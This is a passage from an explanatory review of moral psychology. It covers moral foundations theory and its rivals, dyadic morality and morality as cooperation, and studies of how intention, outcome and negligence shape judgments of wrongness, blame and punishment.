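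The advice to put the signature at the top of a form no longer has any basis, because the new experiments would count against it even if nobody had tampered with the old data. The Ten Commandments result has also lost most of its support. These failures do not show that people ignore their self-image when they cheat. In 2019, Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined 90 experiments in which more than 44,000 people reported private events, such as die rolls, for money. Nobody could catch them lying, but they passed up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Reminders of morality did not produce this restraint, though some of it may come from wanting to seem honest to others.

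Haidt's model loses what had looked like its most direct evidence that a feeling can cause a moral verdict. The evidence that people answer dilemmas quickly, defend views they never held and sometimes run out of reasons never depended on disgust. The studies of patients with ventromedial damage didn't either, and they remain the better evidence that emotion contributes to moral judgment. Later claims that purity is a separate moral foundation, or that intent counts for less when people judge impure acts, must also be tested separately. People who are easily disgusted may condemn incest more harshly than others do, even if a bad smell in the room doesn't change anyone's verdict.

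## Moral foundations theory and its rivals

The disgust experiments bear on only one kind of moral concern, purity. Moral foundations theory, which Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004, holds that purity is one of several evolved moral concerns, called foundations, and that cultures and political groups weight them differently. It keeps the idea from Haidt's social intuitionist model that moral judgments begin as intuitions, and adds a list of what those intuitions are about. Its two main rivals are the theory of dyadic morality, which traces every moral judgment to perceived harm, and morality as cooperation, which derives moral rules from game theory.

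### The five foundations and the political claim

Haidt and Joseph drew up their list by reviewing evolutionary psychology and anthropology, including Shweder's work in India. Each foundation corresponds to a problem that our ancestors faced repeatedly. Care comes from the need to protect children and other vulnerable people, fairness from the need for partners who don't cheat, loyalty from competition between coalitions, authority from life in hierarchies, and purity from the danger of parasites and contamination.

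Supporters of the theory call the foundations innate, meaning that the mind is ready in advance to learn concerns of these kinds. Cultures can build very different moral rules on them. Brahmans whom Shweder's group interviewed thought it wrong for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death, because they believed that death pollutes. According to the theory, this local rule builds on a universal readiness to see some things as polluting.

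In 2013, Jesse Graham, Haidt and several colleagues set out five criteria for calling a concern a foundation. People must often appeal to it when judging conduct that doesn't affect them, and they must react to violations with automatic feelings. It must be widespread across cultures, though not necessarily universal. There must be evidence that humans are innately prepared to acquire it, and an evolutionary explanation that scientists had already worked out for other reasons. The list of foundations is therefore open to revision. The evidence people usually cite for a foundation is far from enough to meet these criteria, since a questionnaire can show that people endorse a concern but not that they are innately prepared to acquire it.

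The theory is best known for a claim about politics. Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations*, reported four studies. Participants rated how relevant various concerns were to their moral judgments, judged statements and scenarios, and considered trading their values for money. In the fourth study, the researchers counted words related to each foundation in sermons. Liberals consistently relied more on care and fairness than on loyalty, authority and purity, while conservatives relied on all five more equally. Conservatives also care about harm. In American samples, they score only slightly lower than liberals on care and fairness, and the gaps are larger on the other three foundations.

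The size of these differences depends on who answers. Much of the early evidence came from visitors to YourMorals.org, a website run by the theory's developers. *Moral foundations and political orientation* (Kivikangas et al., 2021) compared 192,870 of the site's users with 33,804 people from 89 other samples. The basic pattern held in both groups, but the differences were larger among the site's users, partly because they were unusually interested in politics. The associations also varied between countries, between Black and White respondents, and with whether researchers asked about social or economic conservatism. Most of the samples were American, so the estimates are less informative about politics elsewhere.

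### The questionnaire and its revision

Critics of the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire pointed out that its fairness items mixed two ideas. Someone who thinks everybody should have the same income and someone who thinks hard workers should earn more can both sincerely say that fairness matters to them.

Atari and colleagues therefore replaced fairness with two foundations, equality and proportionality. They wrote 116 new statements and kept 36 after testing them in 25 populations. They dropped the questions about how relevant a consideration is, because those questions made the scales less consistent. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well). The last column below gives the predicted shift to the right on a 10-point left-right scale for each extra point on a foundation, holding the other five constant. It is based on 3,902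 people in 19 countries who placed themselves on that scale.

| Foundation | Sample item | Shift to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Care | "Caring for people who have suffered is an important virtue." | −0.25 |
| Equality | "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income." | −0.57 |
| Proportionality | "I think people who are more hardworking should end up with more money." | +0.30 |
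| Loyalty | "It upsets me when people have no loyalty to their country." | +0.24 |
| Authority | "I think obedience to parents is an important virtue." | +0.55 |
| Purity | "I believe chastity is an important virtue." | +0.13 |

The theory predicts this pattern, but the shifts are modest. Someone one point higher on purity, on a scale four points long, would on average be about an eighth of a point further right. The equality items are also almost political opinions themselves. A person who wants equal incomes is on the economic left by most definitions, so we can't learn much from the −0.57 about where left-wing views come from.

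Splitting fairness into equality and proportionality seems right. Across the 19 countries, the two had an average correlation of 0.21, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. Someone can want both rewards for merit and less inequality, because the two are not opposite ends of one scale. But Atari's group justified the split by citing earlier theories and showing that the items form separate clusters. This does not meet the five criteria, which also require evidence of innate preparation.

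The revision also undermined the theory's division of the foundations into two groups. Supporters had called care and fairness "individualizing" foundations, which protect individuals, and the other three "binding" foundations, which hold groups together. Americans' answers do fall into two similar clusters, but in 16 of the 19 other populations, all six foundations formed a single cluster. Ireland and New Zealand came close to the American pattern, while in Peru equality clustered with purity. The two-part scheme that researchers use to explain American politics may therefore fit poorly outside a few English-speaking countries.

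### Whether scores mean the same thing in different countries

Comparing countries requires measurement invariance, which psychologists test with a simple model of how people answer an item:

answer = intercept + loading × concern

Here "concern" is the strength of the underlying moral concern, which nobody can observe directly. The loading is how much an answer rises with each extra point of concern. The intercept covers everything else that raises or lowers answers across a whole country, such as a flattering translation or a well-known proverb.

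Suppose that people in country A have an average purity concern of 3 and people in country B an average of 2.5. They respond to the statement that one should treat the body like a temple. The loading is 0.8 in both countries, but the intercept is 1 in A and 1.8 in B, where the phrase is familiar from religious services. The average answers are:

A: 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4

B: 1.8 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 3.8

Comparing two countries' average purity scores is safe only if the questionnaire items have the same intercepts and loadings in both. An item's intercept is the answer expected at a baseline level of concern, and its loading is how far answers move as concern rises. If the intercepts differ, country B could appear to care more about purity than country A when it cares less. If B's loading were 0.4, half of A's, a one-point difference in concern between two people would move their answers only half as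 far in B as in A. That alone could make the link between purity and voting, for example, look different in the two countries. More basically, the items must group into the same foundations in both places.

Iurino and Saucier (2018), in *Testing Measurement Invariance of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire Across 27 Countries*, tested whether a 20-item version of the original questionnaire measures the same foundations in different countries. They had difficulty fitting a five-foundation model across the countries, so they could not compare averages. They also point out that the original validation sample was narrow, with 80 percent of participants from the United States, 87 percent White, and the average participant having at least finished college.

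Doğruyol and colleagues (2019) obtained a more favorable result in a study of 30 societies. In *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, they report finding the same five groups of items in WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures. But the loadings differed, so even this result would not justify comparing scores across cultures. Atari's group objects that the study classed very different societies together as "non-WEIRD", which could hide disagreements among them. Researchers working in single countries have also had difficulties. In Britain, two broad factors, compassion and traditionalism, seemed to describe the answers better than five foundations, and in Iran the researchers struggled to translate an item about acts being "unnatural".

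The revised questionnaire does better. Its six groups of items appeared in all 19 countries, and the answers were consistent enough within each foundation. By the usual rule, averages are comparable if no more than 25 percent of the intercepts differ across countries. The figure was 5 percent for care and just under 25 percent for loyalty, but about 40 percent for purity, where the temple item was the least comparable. The purity scale mostly measures attitudes to sex. The temple item had a loading of only 0.21 on it, compared with 0.84 for the item on chastity and 0.79 for one admiring people who stay virgins until marriage.

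This matters because purity shows the largest cultural difference. Atari's group found that a country's cultural distance from the United States had a correlation of 0.43 with its purity scores and between 0.15 and 0.25 with its scores on the other five foundations. The difference in purity is probably real, since people in Egypt averaged 4.19 and people in Ireland 2.51, and translation problems alone are very unlikely to produce a gap that large. But its size is uncertain, and the theory depends on purity more than on any other foundation. The samples were also online panels of about 200 people per country, which would miss many poor and rural people.

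### Whether moral foundations cause political views

According to moral foundations theory, people's intuitions shape their politics, so those with strong intuitions about authority become conservatives. The correlations between moral views and politics would look the same if people first became conservatives, perhaps because their parents were, and then learned which principles conservatives endorse.

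In 2019, Peter Hatemi, Charles Crabtree and Kevin Smith tested whether moral intuitions shape political views or the other way around. They used panel studies, which ask the same people the same questions at different times. If intuitions shape politics, people's foundation scores should predict how their political views later change. The researchers found consistent evidence for the reverse, with political views predicting later foundation scores. Smith and other colleagues had already reported that people's foundation scores change a good deal over time, which is a problem for the idea that moral foundations are the stable basis of ideology.

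These studies weaken the causal claim, but panel data can mislead when one questionnaire is noisier than the other. Suppose that moral concern and ideology have a true correlation of 0.5, that neither ever changes, and that neither causes the other. Researchers measure ideology perfectly, but their measure of concern has a reliability of 0.6, close to the internal consistency of the original fairness items. The observed correlation is then 0.5 × √0.6, or 0.39. When the researchers predict later concern scores from earlier ones plus ideology, the standardized effect of ideology is:

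(0.39 − 0.6 × 0.39) / (1 − 0.39²) = 0.18

The effect of concern on later ideology is zero. Ideology appears to drive morality only because it carries information about people's true concerns that the first questionnaire missed. Measurement error of this kind could explain some of the panel studies' findings and some of the instability. The safest reading is that nobody has shown that foundations cause ideology, and that influence in the other direction is at least as plausible. Hatemi's group accepts that the two are related.

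### Comparing concrete violations

If Haidt is right that people don't know what produces their moral judgments, their questionnaire answers may just reflect the principles that fit their politics.

Blumenau and Lauderdale (2025), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, asked people to compare specific wrongs instead. YouGov surveyed 2,375 Americans and 1,598 Britons, using 74 short stories that each described a violation of one of the original five foundations. Each respondent saw six random pairs of stories and said which act was worse or that they were about the same. One pair compared a man who lied about how many days he had taken off work with a man who punished his dog by leaving it out in the rain.

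The researchers analyzed the answers with a Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank chess players from their games. It gives each act a severity score s. Leaving ties aside, the probability that people pick act 1 as worse than act 2 is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

P is 50 percent if the two scores are equal, 73 percent if act 1 is one point more severe, and 88 percent if it is two points more severe. Estimating the scores separately for the left and the right shows whether the two sides rank the acts alike. In a second experiment, 2,321 Americans compared items from the original questionnaire in the same way.

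| Groups compared | Correlation, concrete acts | Correlation, questionnaire items |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right, Britain | 0.94 | – |
| Left and right, United States | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| Strongly left and strongly right, Britain | 0.63 | – |
| Strongly liberal and strongly conservative, United States | 0.82 | 0.05 |

Donald Trump's and Joe Biden's 2020 voters also ranked the acts almost identically (0.95). The questionnaire items still showed the usual political divide, so asking for comparisons doesn't by itself explain the agreement on concrete acts. The estimates for the political extremes are rough because fewer than one in twenty Britons described themselves as strongly left or right.

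People on the right put somewhat more weight on loyalty and authority, and somewhat less on care, than people on the left, as the theory predicts. But they still thought the care violations worse, on average, than the violations of loyalty or authority. The two sides hardly differed on fairness and didn't differ on purity, supposedly one of the deepest divides. Which foundation an act violated explained only about a third of the variation in how bad it seemed.

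A high correlation across 74 stories partly reflects agreement that serious offenses are worse than petty ones. There could still be small, consistent differences that matter in an election. Comparisons also can't show whether one side condemns everything more harshly, because they measure only relative severity. In an earlier study, Scott Clifford and colleagues, who wrote the stories, asked 416 younger Americans to rate each act separately and did find a strong link between conservatism and condemning impurity. The sample was small and not representative, but the difference in format may matter too.

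The stories also avoid politics on purpose. Blumenau and Lauderdale reply that people asked about abortion might just repeat their party's position, which would reveal nothing about their intuitions. That's a fair reason, but leaving politics out means the study can't show how people judge abortion, flag burning or immigration, the disputes that the theory was meant to explain. The study does make it unlikely that liberals and conservatives have fundamentally different moral minds. The dyadic theory is an attempt to explain why they disagree on those issues.

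### Dyadic morality

In their theory of dyadic morality, Kurt Gray and his colleagues argue that people judge an act immoral when it resembles a template with two roles: an agent who intentionally causes damage and a vulnerable patient who suffers it. "Dyadic" refers to this pair. When people read that a man "intentionally gished" a little girl, who cried, the structure of the sentence is enough to make them think he did something wrong, even though "gish" is not a word.

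According to the theory of dyadic morality, people judge an act immoral when it breaks a norm, provokes negative feeling and seems to harm someone. An adult who spits in his soup before eating it breaks a norm and disgusts the other diners, but few people would call him immoral, because nobody seems to suffer. Perceived harm separates immoral acts from those that are merely rude or revolting, and the more harm people see in an act, the more immoral it should seem to them.

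Harm here means perceived harm, which people sense intuitively and which may not be real. This allows for cultural variety. Gray and Pratt (2025) explain in *Morality in our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics* that perceptions of harm everywhere combine intention, causation and suffering, but culture affects where people see them, so the victim may be a child, a soul, a nation or a river. Moral foundations theory would treat the American singer Anita Bryant's 1970s campaign against gay rights as a matter of purity, but she argued that gay rights would corrupt children and eventually destroy the family and the country. On the dyadic view, loyalty and purity are labels for different kinds of value, like genres of music, rather than separate mechanisms in the mind.

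*The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* adds that liberals moralize purity too, but tend to find defilement in pollution, whereas conservatives find it in certain sexual acts. The purity items in the questionnaires emphasize chastity, so they would miss this liberal concern.

Gray's group also claims that seeing harm makes an act seem wrong and that judging an act wrong makes people see a victim. In 2014, Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward found that people answering under time pressure saw more of a victim in supposedly harmless wrongs than people who could take their time. If people only invented harms afterwards to justify their judgments, as Haidt holds, time pressure should have had the opposite effect.

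But two-way causation makes the theory hard to test. A strong correlation between perceived harm and condemnation fits the theory whichever comes first, and it also fits Haidt's view that people come up with the harm after they have condemned the act. Turiel's reply to Shweder had a similar weakness, but Gray's version is easier to test because researchers can ask people what harm they perceive. It would be hard to defend if many people condemned acts in which they saw no harm.

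### Disagreement about who is vulnerable

If everyone's morality rests on harm, political conflict needs another explanation. In *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, Womick, Kubin and colleagues (2026) propose that liberals and conservatives differ in their "assumptions of vulnerability", or beliefs about who is especially open to harm and mistreatment. They ran twelve studies with more than 6,000 participants in total, according to the University at Buffalo (2026).

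The studies focused on four groups of possible victims: the environment, marginalized people such as immigrants and transgender people, powerful people such as police officers and CEOs, and the divine. Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*, reports that among 932 participants, liberals rated the environment and the marginalized as more vulnerable than conservatives did, while conservatives gave higher ratings to the powerful and the divine. The same pattern appeared among 1,832 religious Americans, and among 403 people who saw abstract definitions of the four groups without loaded examples such as "immigrants".

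The two sides disagreed less about which groups were more vulnerable than about how much more vulnerable they were. Even people on the far right thought transgender people and immigrants were more vulnerable than police officers and CEOs. People on the far left saw a huge gap between these groups and thought CEOs were almost invulnerable, while people on the far right saw vulnerability as more evenly spread. This would explain why the two sides can hear the same story about a police shooting or a protest and each complain that the other ignores the victim.

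Womick's group tested the theory against moral foundations theory by asking 484 people for their positions on eight political issues. Assumptions of vulnerability explained some of the variation that moral foundations did not, and they predicted positions much better on issues involving the environment and marginalized groups. But the comparison favors the new measure, because a question about how vulnerable transgender people are is far closer to a question about transgender rights than a statement about chastity or obedience is. The more specific measure would probably predict better even if moral foundations made people see transgender people as vulnerable.

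It is also unclear what people mean when they say that the flag or God is vulnerable to harm. Some may mean it literally, while others may be expressing their view that burning a flag or mocking God is wrong, in which case the rating restates the moral judgment instead of explaining it.

Two of the studies go beyond ratings. In one, 186 people chose between pairs of real charities, knowing that the researchers would donate money accordingly, and tended to favor the groups they had rated as vulnerable. In the other, 506 people judged a wealthy executive who refused to give money to a homeless person. They judged the refusal less harshly if they had first written about how the executive might be vulnerable, and more harshly if they had written about the homeless person's vulnerability. This is evidence that beliefs about vulnerability can change moral judgments, but both theories agree that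 refusing to help someone in need is a matter of harm. They disagree about whether making a flag seem more vulnerable would make burning it seem worse, which the experiment didn't test. All the samples were American and mostly White.

### Morality as cooperation

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry starts from a different complaint. Haidt and Joseph compiled their list by reviewing what other scholars had found, so nothing in the theory explains why there should be five foundations instead of four or nine. Curry's theory holds that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. Game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others do, can then say in advance what the moral rules should be. He and his colleagues identify seven kinds:

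| Problem of cooperation | What people should regard as good |
|---|---|
| Helping relatives, who share one's genes | Caring for family |
| Coordinating with others for mutual benefit | Loyalty to the group |
| Exchanging favors over time without being cheated | Returning favors, keeping promises |
| Settling contests by showing strength | Bravery |
| Settling contests by giving way | Deference to superiors |
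| Dividing something that several people want | Fair shares |
| Deciding who keeps what someone already holds | Respect for property |

The first problem has a well-known solution in evolutionary biology, Hamilton's rule. A gene for helping a relative can spread if r × b > c, where c is the helper's loss, b is the relative's gain, and r is how closely they are related. Suppose the helper loses 1 unit and the relative gains 3. For a full sibling, r is 0.5, so r × b is 1.5, which exceeds the helper's loss. For a first cousin, r is 0.125, so r × b is only 0.375. Evolution should therefore favor stronger feelings of duty to a sister than to a cousin.

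Property shows how a convention can emerge from conflict. Suppose two people want a fruit tree worth 4 to each of them. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning the tree or suffering an injury worth −10, so each can expect (4 − 10) / 2 = −3. If they instead follow the rule that whoever got there first keeps the tree, and each is first half the time, they average 2 each. Neither gains by breaking the rule on their own. A latecomer who attacks an owner willing to fight can expect −3 instead of 0, and an owner who agrees to share gets 2 instead of 4. Such a rule can last even if nobody values property for its own sake, but people who do will find it easier to follow.

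Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested the theory in 2019 with ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies. They looked for passages showing whether people regarded any of the seven kinds of behavior as morally good or bad. In 961 of the 962 cases they found, people regarded the behavior as good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired someone who stole openly because it showed that the thief was not afraid of others. Even this fits the theory in a way, since people valued a display of strength above respect for property. Most of the seven values appeared in most of the societies, and they were about equally common in every region.

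This is impressive evidence that people in many societies value certain kinds of cooperation. It does not show that morality consists only of cooperation, because the team searched for its own seven categories. A rule against eating pork or touching a corpse would not have counted for or against the theory. Ethnographers also choose what to write down, so if the record of one society doesn't mention a value, that is weak evidence that people there lacked it.

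The seven categories partly match the moral foundations. Group loyalty and deference resemble the loyalty and authority foundations, while family, reciprocity, bravery and property have no foundation of their own. Curry's list omits purity and care for strangers as such.

### A test on acts that harm nobody

Purity is a good place to compare the three theories because they make different predictions about degrading but harmless acts, such as a man secretly eating his dog after it has died in an accident. Moral foundations theory predicts that people with strong purity concerns will condemn him even if they see no harm. Dyadic morality predicts that they will condemn him only to the extent that they see harm, perhaps to the dog's dignity or his own character. Morality as cooperation predicts little moral condemnation, since he has cheated nobody and let nobody down.

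The third prediction has the least support. In Blumenau and Lauderdale's experiments, people in both countries judged the purity violations about as severe as violations of care and fairness, and worse than those of loyalty and authority. Blumenau and Lauderdale concede that their purity stories may have been extreme examples, but under a theory that leaves purity out, people should not find such acts worse than disloyalty. One could reply that someone who degrades himself in private may be an unreliable partner, but by that reasoning nearly any act people disapprove of could count as a failure of cooperation.

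Choosing between the other two requires knowing whether people saw harm. Haidt presented stories like the one about the flag to people in Philadelphia and Brazil and asked them about this. Students at elite universities mostly treated the acts as matters of convention or taste. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, condemned them as moral wrongs, and how much the acts bothered them predicted their verdicts better than how much harm they saw. This result favors Haidt, but the later studies of Julie and Mark favor Gray, because nearly everyone who condemned the pair doubted that the affair was harmless.

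Experiments that change perceived harm are more informative than either. Stanley's group found that reminding people of possible harm made them condemn supposedly harmless acts only slightly more. Some of McHugh's participants condemned Julie and Mark without being able to give any reason, including harm.

Harm explains much of what moral foundations theory attributes to purity, but probably not all of it. The remainder is too small to support the claim that liberals and conservatives judge by different foundations. It could also come from a learned taboo as easily as from an evolved concern with contamination.

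## Intention, causation and outcome in blame

Moral foundations theory and its rivals are about which kinds of acts people condemn. But people also judge the same act differently depending on whether the agent meant to do it, what the agent knew and how things turned out. How much each factor matters depends on which moral judgment the researcher asks for.

### Wrongness, blame, punishment and character

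People make separate judgments about whether an act is wrong, whether a person is to blame for something they did or brought about, what punishment they deserve for it, and what their character is like in general. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, objects that researchers have used many different questions to measure "moral judgment", which makes their results hard to compare. People often blame each other for accidents, but in a random sample of 100 uses of "morally wrong", Malle found only one that arguably referred to something unintentional.

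Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, used stories that separate these judgments. In one, Jenny is in a sculpture class, welding a piece of metal that her partner is holding. Three of the versions are:

- **Attempted harm:** Jenny wants to burn her partner's hand and thinks the heat will travel down the metal, but her partner happens to let go.
- **Accidental harm:** Jenny only wants to weld the metal and thinks it is safe, but she burns her partner's hand.
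- **Completed harm:** Jenny wants to burn her partner's hand, expects to do so, and does.

People judge attempted harm to be nearly as wrong as completed harm, but think it deserves less blame and punishment. They see little wrong in causing harm by accident, but still slightly blame the person who caused it.

Jenny's character should look about as bad whether or not her partner lets go, since her motives are the same. *Mental states*, a review of this research by Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), reports that character judgments rely heavily on motives and desires. A person's character can also look bad when the act does not seem wrong. People think worse of a chief executive who asks for a marble table engraved with their own likeness than of one who asks for a cash bonus, though they judge neither request wrong.

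### Cushman's two processes

Cushman wrote eight stories, each in eight versions that varied whether the agent expected harm, wanted it and caused it. Groups of 160 people each answered one kind of question. The table shows the share of variation in average ratings between versions of the same story that each factor explained.

| Judgment | Expecting harm | Wanting harm | Harm occurring |
|---|---|---|---|
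| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Judgments of wrongness therefore depend almost entirely on what the agent believed and wanted, while judgments of blame and punishment also depend on the outcome. Even for punishment, the agent's state of mind mattered much more than the outcome. These percentages describe differences between versions of a story, so they don't show how much individuals disagree.

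Belief mattered more than desire. In Cushman's example, a host who serves a guest a cake believing it is poisonous does wrong, even without wishing to hurt anyone. Serving an ordinary cake while merely hoping it is poisonous seems much less bad.

He explains the pattern with two processes. In one, people start from a harmful outcome and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start from an action and consider the agent's state of mind. Judgments of wrongness depend only on the second process, while blame and punishment depend on both, and the two processes can compete.

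This leads to the odd prediction that people will punish a failed attempt less if something else harms the victim. Cushman tested it with a story about two runners, Brown and Smith. Brown sprinkles poppy seeds on Smith's salad, wrongly believing that Smith has a deadly allergy to them. In one version Smith is fine. In the other, Smith dies because the salad already contained hazelnuts, which he is allergic to. Brown does the same thing in both versions, but 34.5 percent of people gave him no prison time when Smith died, compared with 19.5 percent when Smith was unharmed. In a second sample the figures were 45 and 16 percent. Cushman calls this "blame blocking". On his account, the death prompts people to look for its cause, and finding that Brown didn't cause it stops some of them from considering what he tried to do.

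The result comes from a single pair of stories. The printed version of the hazelnut story also mistakenly gives the allergy to Brown instead of Smith, which could have confused participants if they read the same text. Evidence from children fits the two-process model better. According to Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, by the age of four or five children consider intention when judging wrongness, but they continue to base their judgments of punishment on outcomes until about seven.

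### Two careless people, one death

Cushman's paper opens with two friends, Hal and Peter, who drink at a bar and drive home. Both lose control on an icy road. Hal hits a tree, and Peter hits and kills a girl. In Massachusetts, Hal could expect a $250 fine and Peter at least two and a half years in prison.

The problem of moral luck, which Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made famous in the 1970s, arises when two people control the same things but their actions have different outcomes. It seems that people should answer only for what they control, yet treating these two people identically also seems wrong.

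In most experiments, each participant sees only one of the two cases. In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery also showed some people both. In their story, Anna leaves her two-year-old son next to a bath while she answers the phone, and returns after five minutes to find him dead in the water. Beth does the same, but her son is still standing where she left him. The first column of figures comes from 196 people who read about one mother, and the second comes from 95 who rated both.

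| Judgment | Effect of the death, one mother each (d) | Gave both mothers the same rating |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 87% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 | 96% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 64% |

When people can compare the cases, most do not think they differ in wrongness or blame. People are more divided about punishment. In a separate group of 89 people, only 52 percent agreed that Anna deserved just as much punishment as Beth. This supports Cushman's view that punishment depends more on outcomes than wrongness does, but not his grouping of blame with punishment, because people in these experiments judged blame much as they judged wrongness.

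Participants always read about Anna first, so some may have repeated their first rating to be consistent. In ordinary life, people also rarely compare an accident with an identical case that ended well. The researchers also investigated why outcomes affect people who see only one case. Among 566 participants, those who read about the death put the probability of an accident at 59 percent on average, compared with 47 percent among those who read about the happy ending. Those who read about the death also agreed more strongly that the mother should have known the danger, but they did not think she had been more aware of it.

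Much of the effect of outcomes may therefore come from judgments of negligence, meaning failure to take proper care. Nobes et al. (2023) likewise argue that perceived negligence strongly affects how people judge those who cause harm unintentionally. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened, probably explains part of this effect. But an accident can also be real evidence that something was dangerous. People reading Cushman's stories could also infer negligence, because Jenny may have been careless even if she sincerely thinks the metal is safe.

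Kneer and Machery conclude that the philosophical puzzle does not arise, because most people don't have the conflicting intuitions. That conclusion goes too far, since a third of their participants still punished the two mothers differently, as courts do. Majority opinion also can't settle whether luck should affect punishment.

### Malle's path model of blame

In 2014, Bertram Malle, Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe proposed that people judge blame by asking a series of questions, where each answer determines the next question. People might do this when a patient falls ill after receiving the wrong drug, for example.

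1. **Event:** Has something happened that violates a norm? Here it has, because patients should get the drugs their doctors prescribe.
2. **Causal role:** Did a person cause it? If the nurse gave the drug, people go on to consider her state of mind. If the factory mislabeled the bottle, they look elsewhere.
3. **Intentionality:** Did the nurse mean to give the wrong drug?
4. **Reasons, if she meant to:** Why did she do it? Wanting to hurt the patient increases blame, while believing that the prescribed drug would have killed him reduces it.
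5. **Preventability, if she did not mean to:** Was it her job to check the label, and could she have done so? She deserves little blame if the lights had failed and she had no time to wait.

Guglielmo and Malle later tested the order by telling people about a bad event and letting them ask for more information. People mostly asked about causes and intentions before reasons or preventability, and they requested information fastest when it came in that order.

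The path model explains blame for accidents by the fact that a careless agent could have prevented the harm, so it doesn't need a separate process that responds only to outcomes. It can also explain blame blocking. When Smith dies, people are trying to explain his death, which Brown did not cause. When nobody dies, they are trying to explain the attempted poisoning, which Brown did carry out.

The model is less informative about how people interpret the answers they get, which they can do unfairly even after asking the right questions in the right order. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues describe an experiment by Monroe and Malle themselves in which strong political partisans heard that a wrongdoer had acted by accident or for a good reason. This information reduced their blame less when the wrongdoer belonged to the other party.

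### The chairman and the environment

In both models, judgments about intention influence blame. In 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe found evidence of influence in the other direction. He asked people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who learns that a new program will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants as much profit as he can get. The company starts the program, and it harms the environment. Eighty-two percent of participants said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Other participants were given the same story, except that the program would help the environment, and only 23 percent of them said that the chairman had helped it intentionally.

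The side-effect effect is one of the most reliable findings in the field. Many Labs 2, a multi-laboratory project published in 2018, repeated the experiment with nearly 8,000 people and found a larger difference (d = 1.75) than the original study did.

There is much less agreement about the explanation. People may exaggerate the chairman's intention to justify blaming him, but patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage, whose emotional responses are weak, show the same asymmetry. In a version Knobe set in Nazi Germany, an executive's decision has the side effect of either violating or complying with a racial identification law. About 81 percent of people said that the executive violated the law intentionally, while 30 percent said that he complied intentionally. Few readers would blame anyone for violating such a law, so the result suggests that breaking a norm affects judgments of intention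 even when the reader rejects the norm.

Knobe thinks people compare the agent's attitude with the one they would normally expect. They expect someone to oppose a harm they know is coming and to welcome a benefit, so indifference to the harm seems close to favoring it, while indifference to the benefit seems more like reluctance.

Edouard Machery proposed that people regard the harm as a drawback that the chairman knowingly accepts to get something else. In one of his stories, a man orders the largest smoothie in the shop and doesn't care that it comes in a special cup. In another version, he doesn't care that it costs a dollar extra. Most people said he paid the extra dollar intentionally, but fewer than half said he got the cup intentionally. Since neither version involves morality, moral judgment cannot be the whole explanation.

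People's responses also depend on which answers they are offered. When Guglielmo and Malle let people choose between several descriptions of what the chairman did, most chose "knowingly" and hardly anyone chose "intentionally". With only a yes-or-no question, people may say yes because "not intentionally" sounds like an excuse. The effect therefore doesn't show that people think the chairman was trying to cause harm. It is also compatible with the path model, in which people notice that someone has violated a norm before they consider intention.

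### Causes and omissions

Norms also affect what people regard as a cause. In an experiment by Knobe and Ben Fraser, a department keeps pens at its front desk for the administrative assistants, and professors are supposed to buy their own. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. The problem would not have occurred if either had left their pen, but people say that the professor caused it and the assistant did not. Similar results occur with machines. If a short circuit requires two wires to touch a battery and only one of them is supposed to touch it, people name the other wire as the cause. They can't be looking for someone to blame in that case, but they may be imagining how things would have gone if everything had worked normally.

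People also tend to judge harmful acts as worse than equally harmful omissions. In a story by Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron, a tennis player wants his opponent to fall ill before a match and knows that a salad dressing will make him ill. Many people think it is worse for the player to recommend the dressing than to stay silent while his opponent orders it, although he wants the same result in both cases. In 2022, Siu Kit Yeung, Tijen Yay and Gilad Feldman combined 21 samples and found a moderate average effect (g = 0.45), with a wide confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77 and some signs of publication bias.

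Cushman and Young (2011) found that people judge acting differently from letting something happen mainly because they see the person who acts as more of a cause. The distinction between harming someone as a means and harming them as a side effect influenced moral judgments mainly through judgments of intention. Both distinctions also affected nonmoral judgments, so they may come from how people understand actions generally.

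Psychologists call the preference for harmful omissions over equally harmful actions "omission bias", but whether it is a mistake depends on one's ethical theory. Consequentialists think the difference between acting and not acting doesn't matter in itself, while many deontologists think killing is worse than letting die.

### Whether intent matters less for impure acts

People generally judge accidents to be much less wrong than intentional acts, but the size of this difference may depend on the kind of wrongdoing. In *When ignorance is no excuse*, Young and Saxe (2011) had 241 people each rate one story about harm, incest or eating something taboo. In the accidental versions, the agent did not know, for example, that their sexual partner was their sibling. Accidental harm received an average wrongness rating of 2.05 out of 7, compared with 4.24 for accidental incest and 5.28 for accidentally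 eating or drinking something taboo. Intentional acts of all three kinds received ratings above 6.

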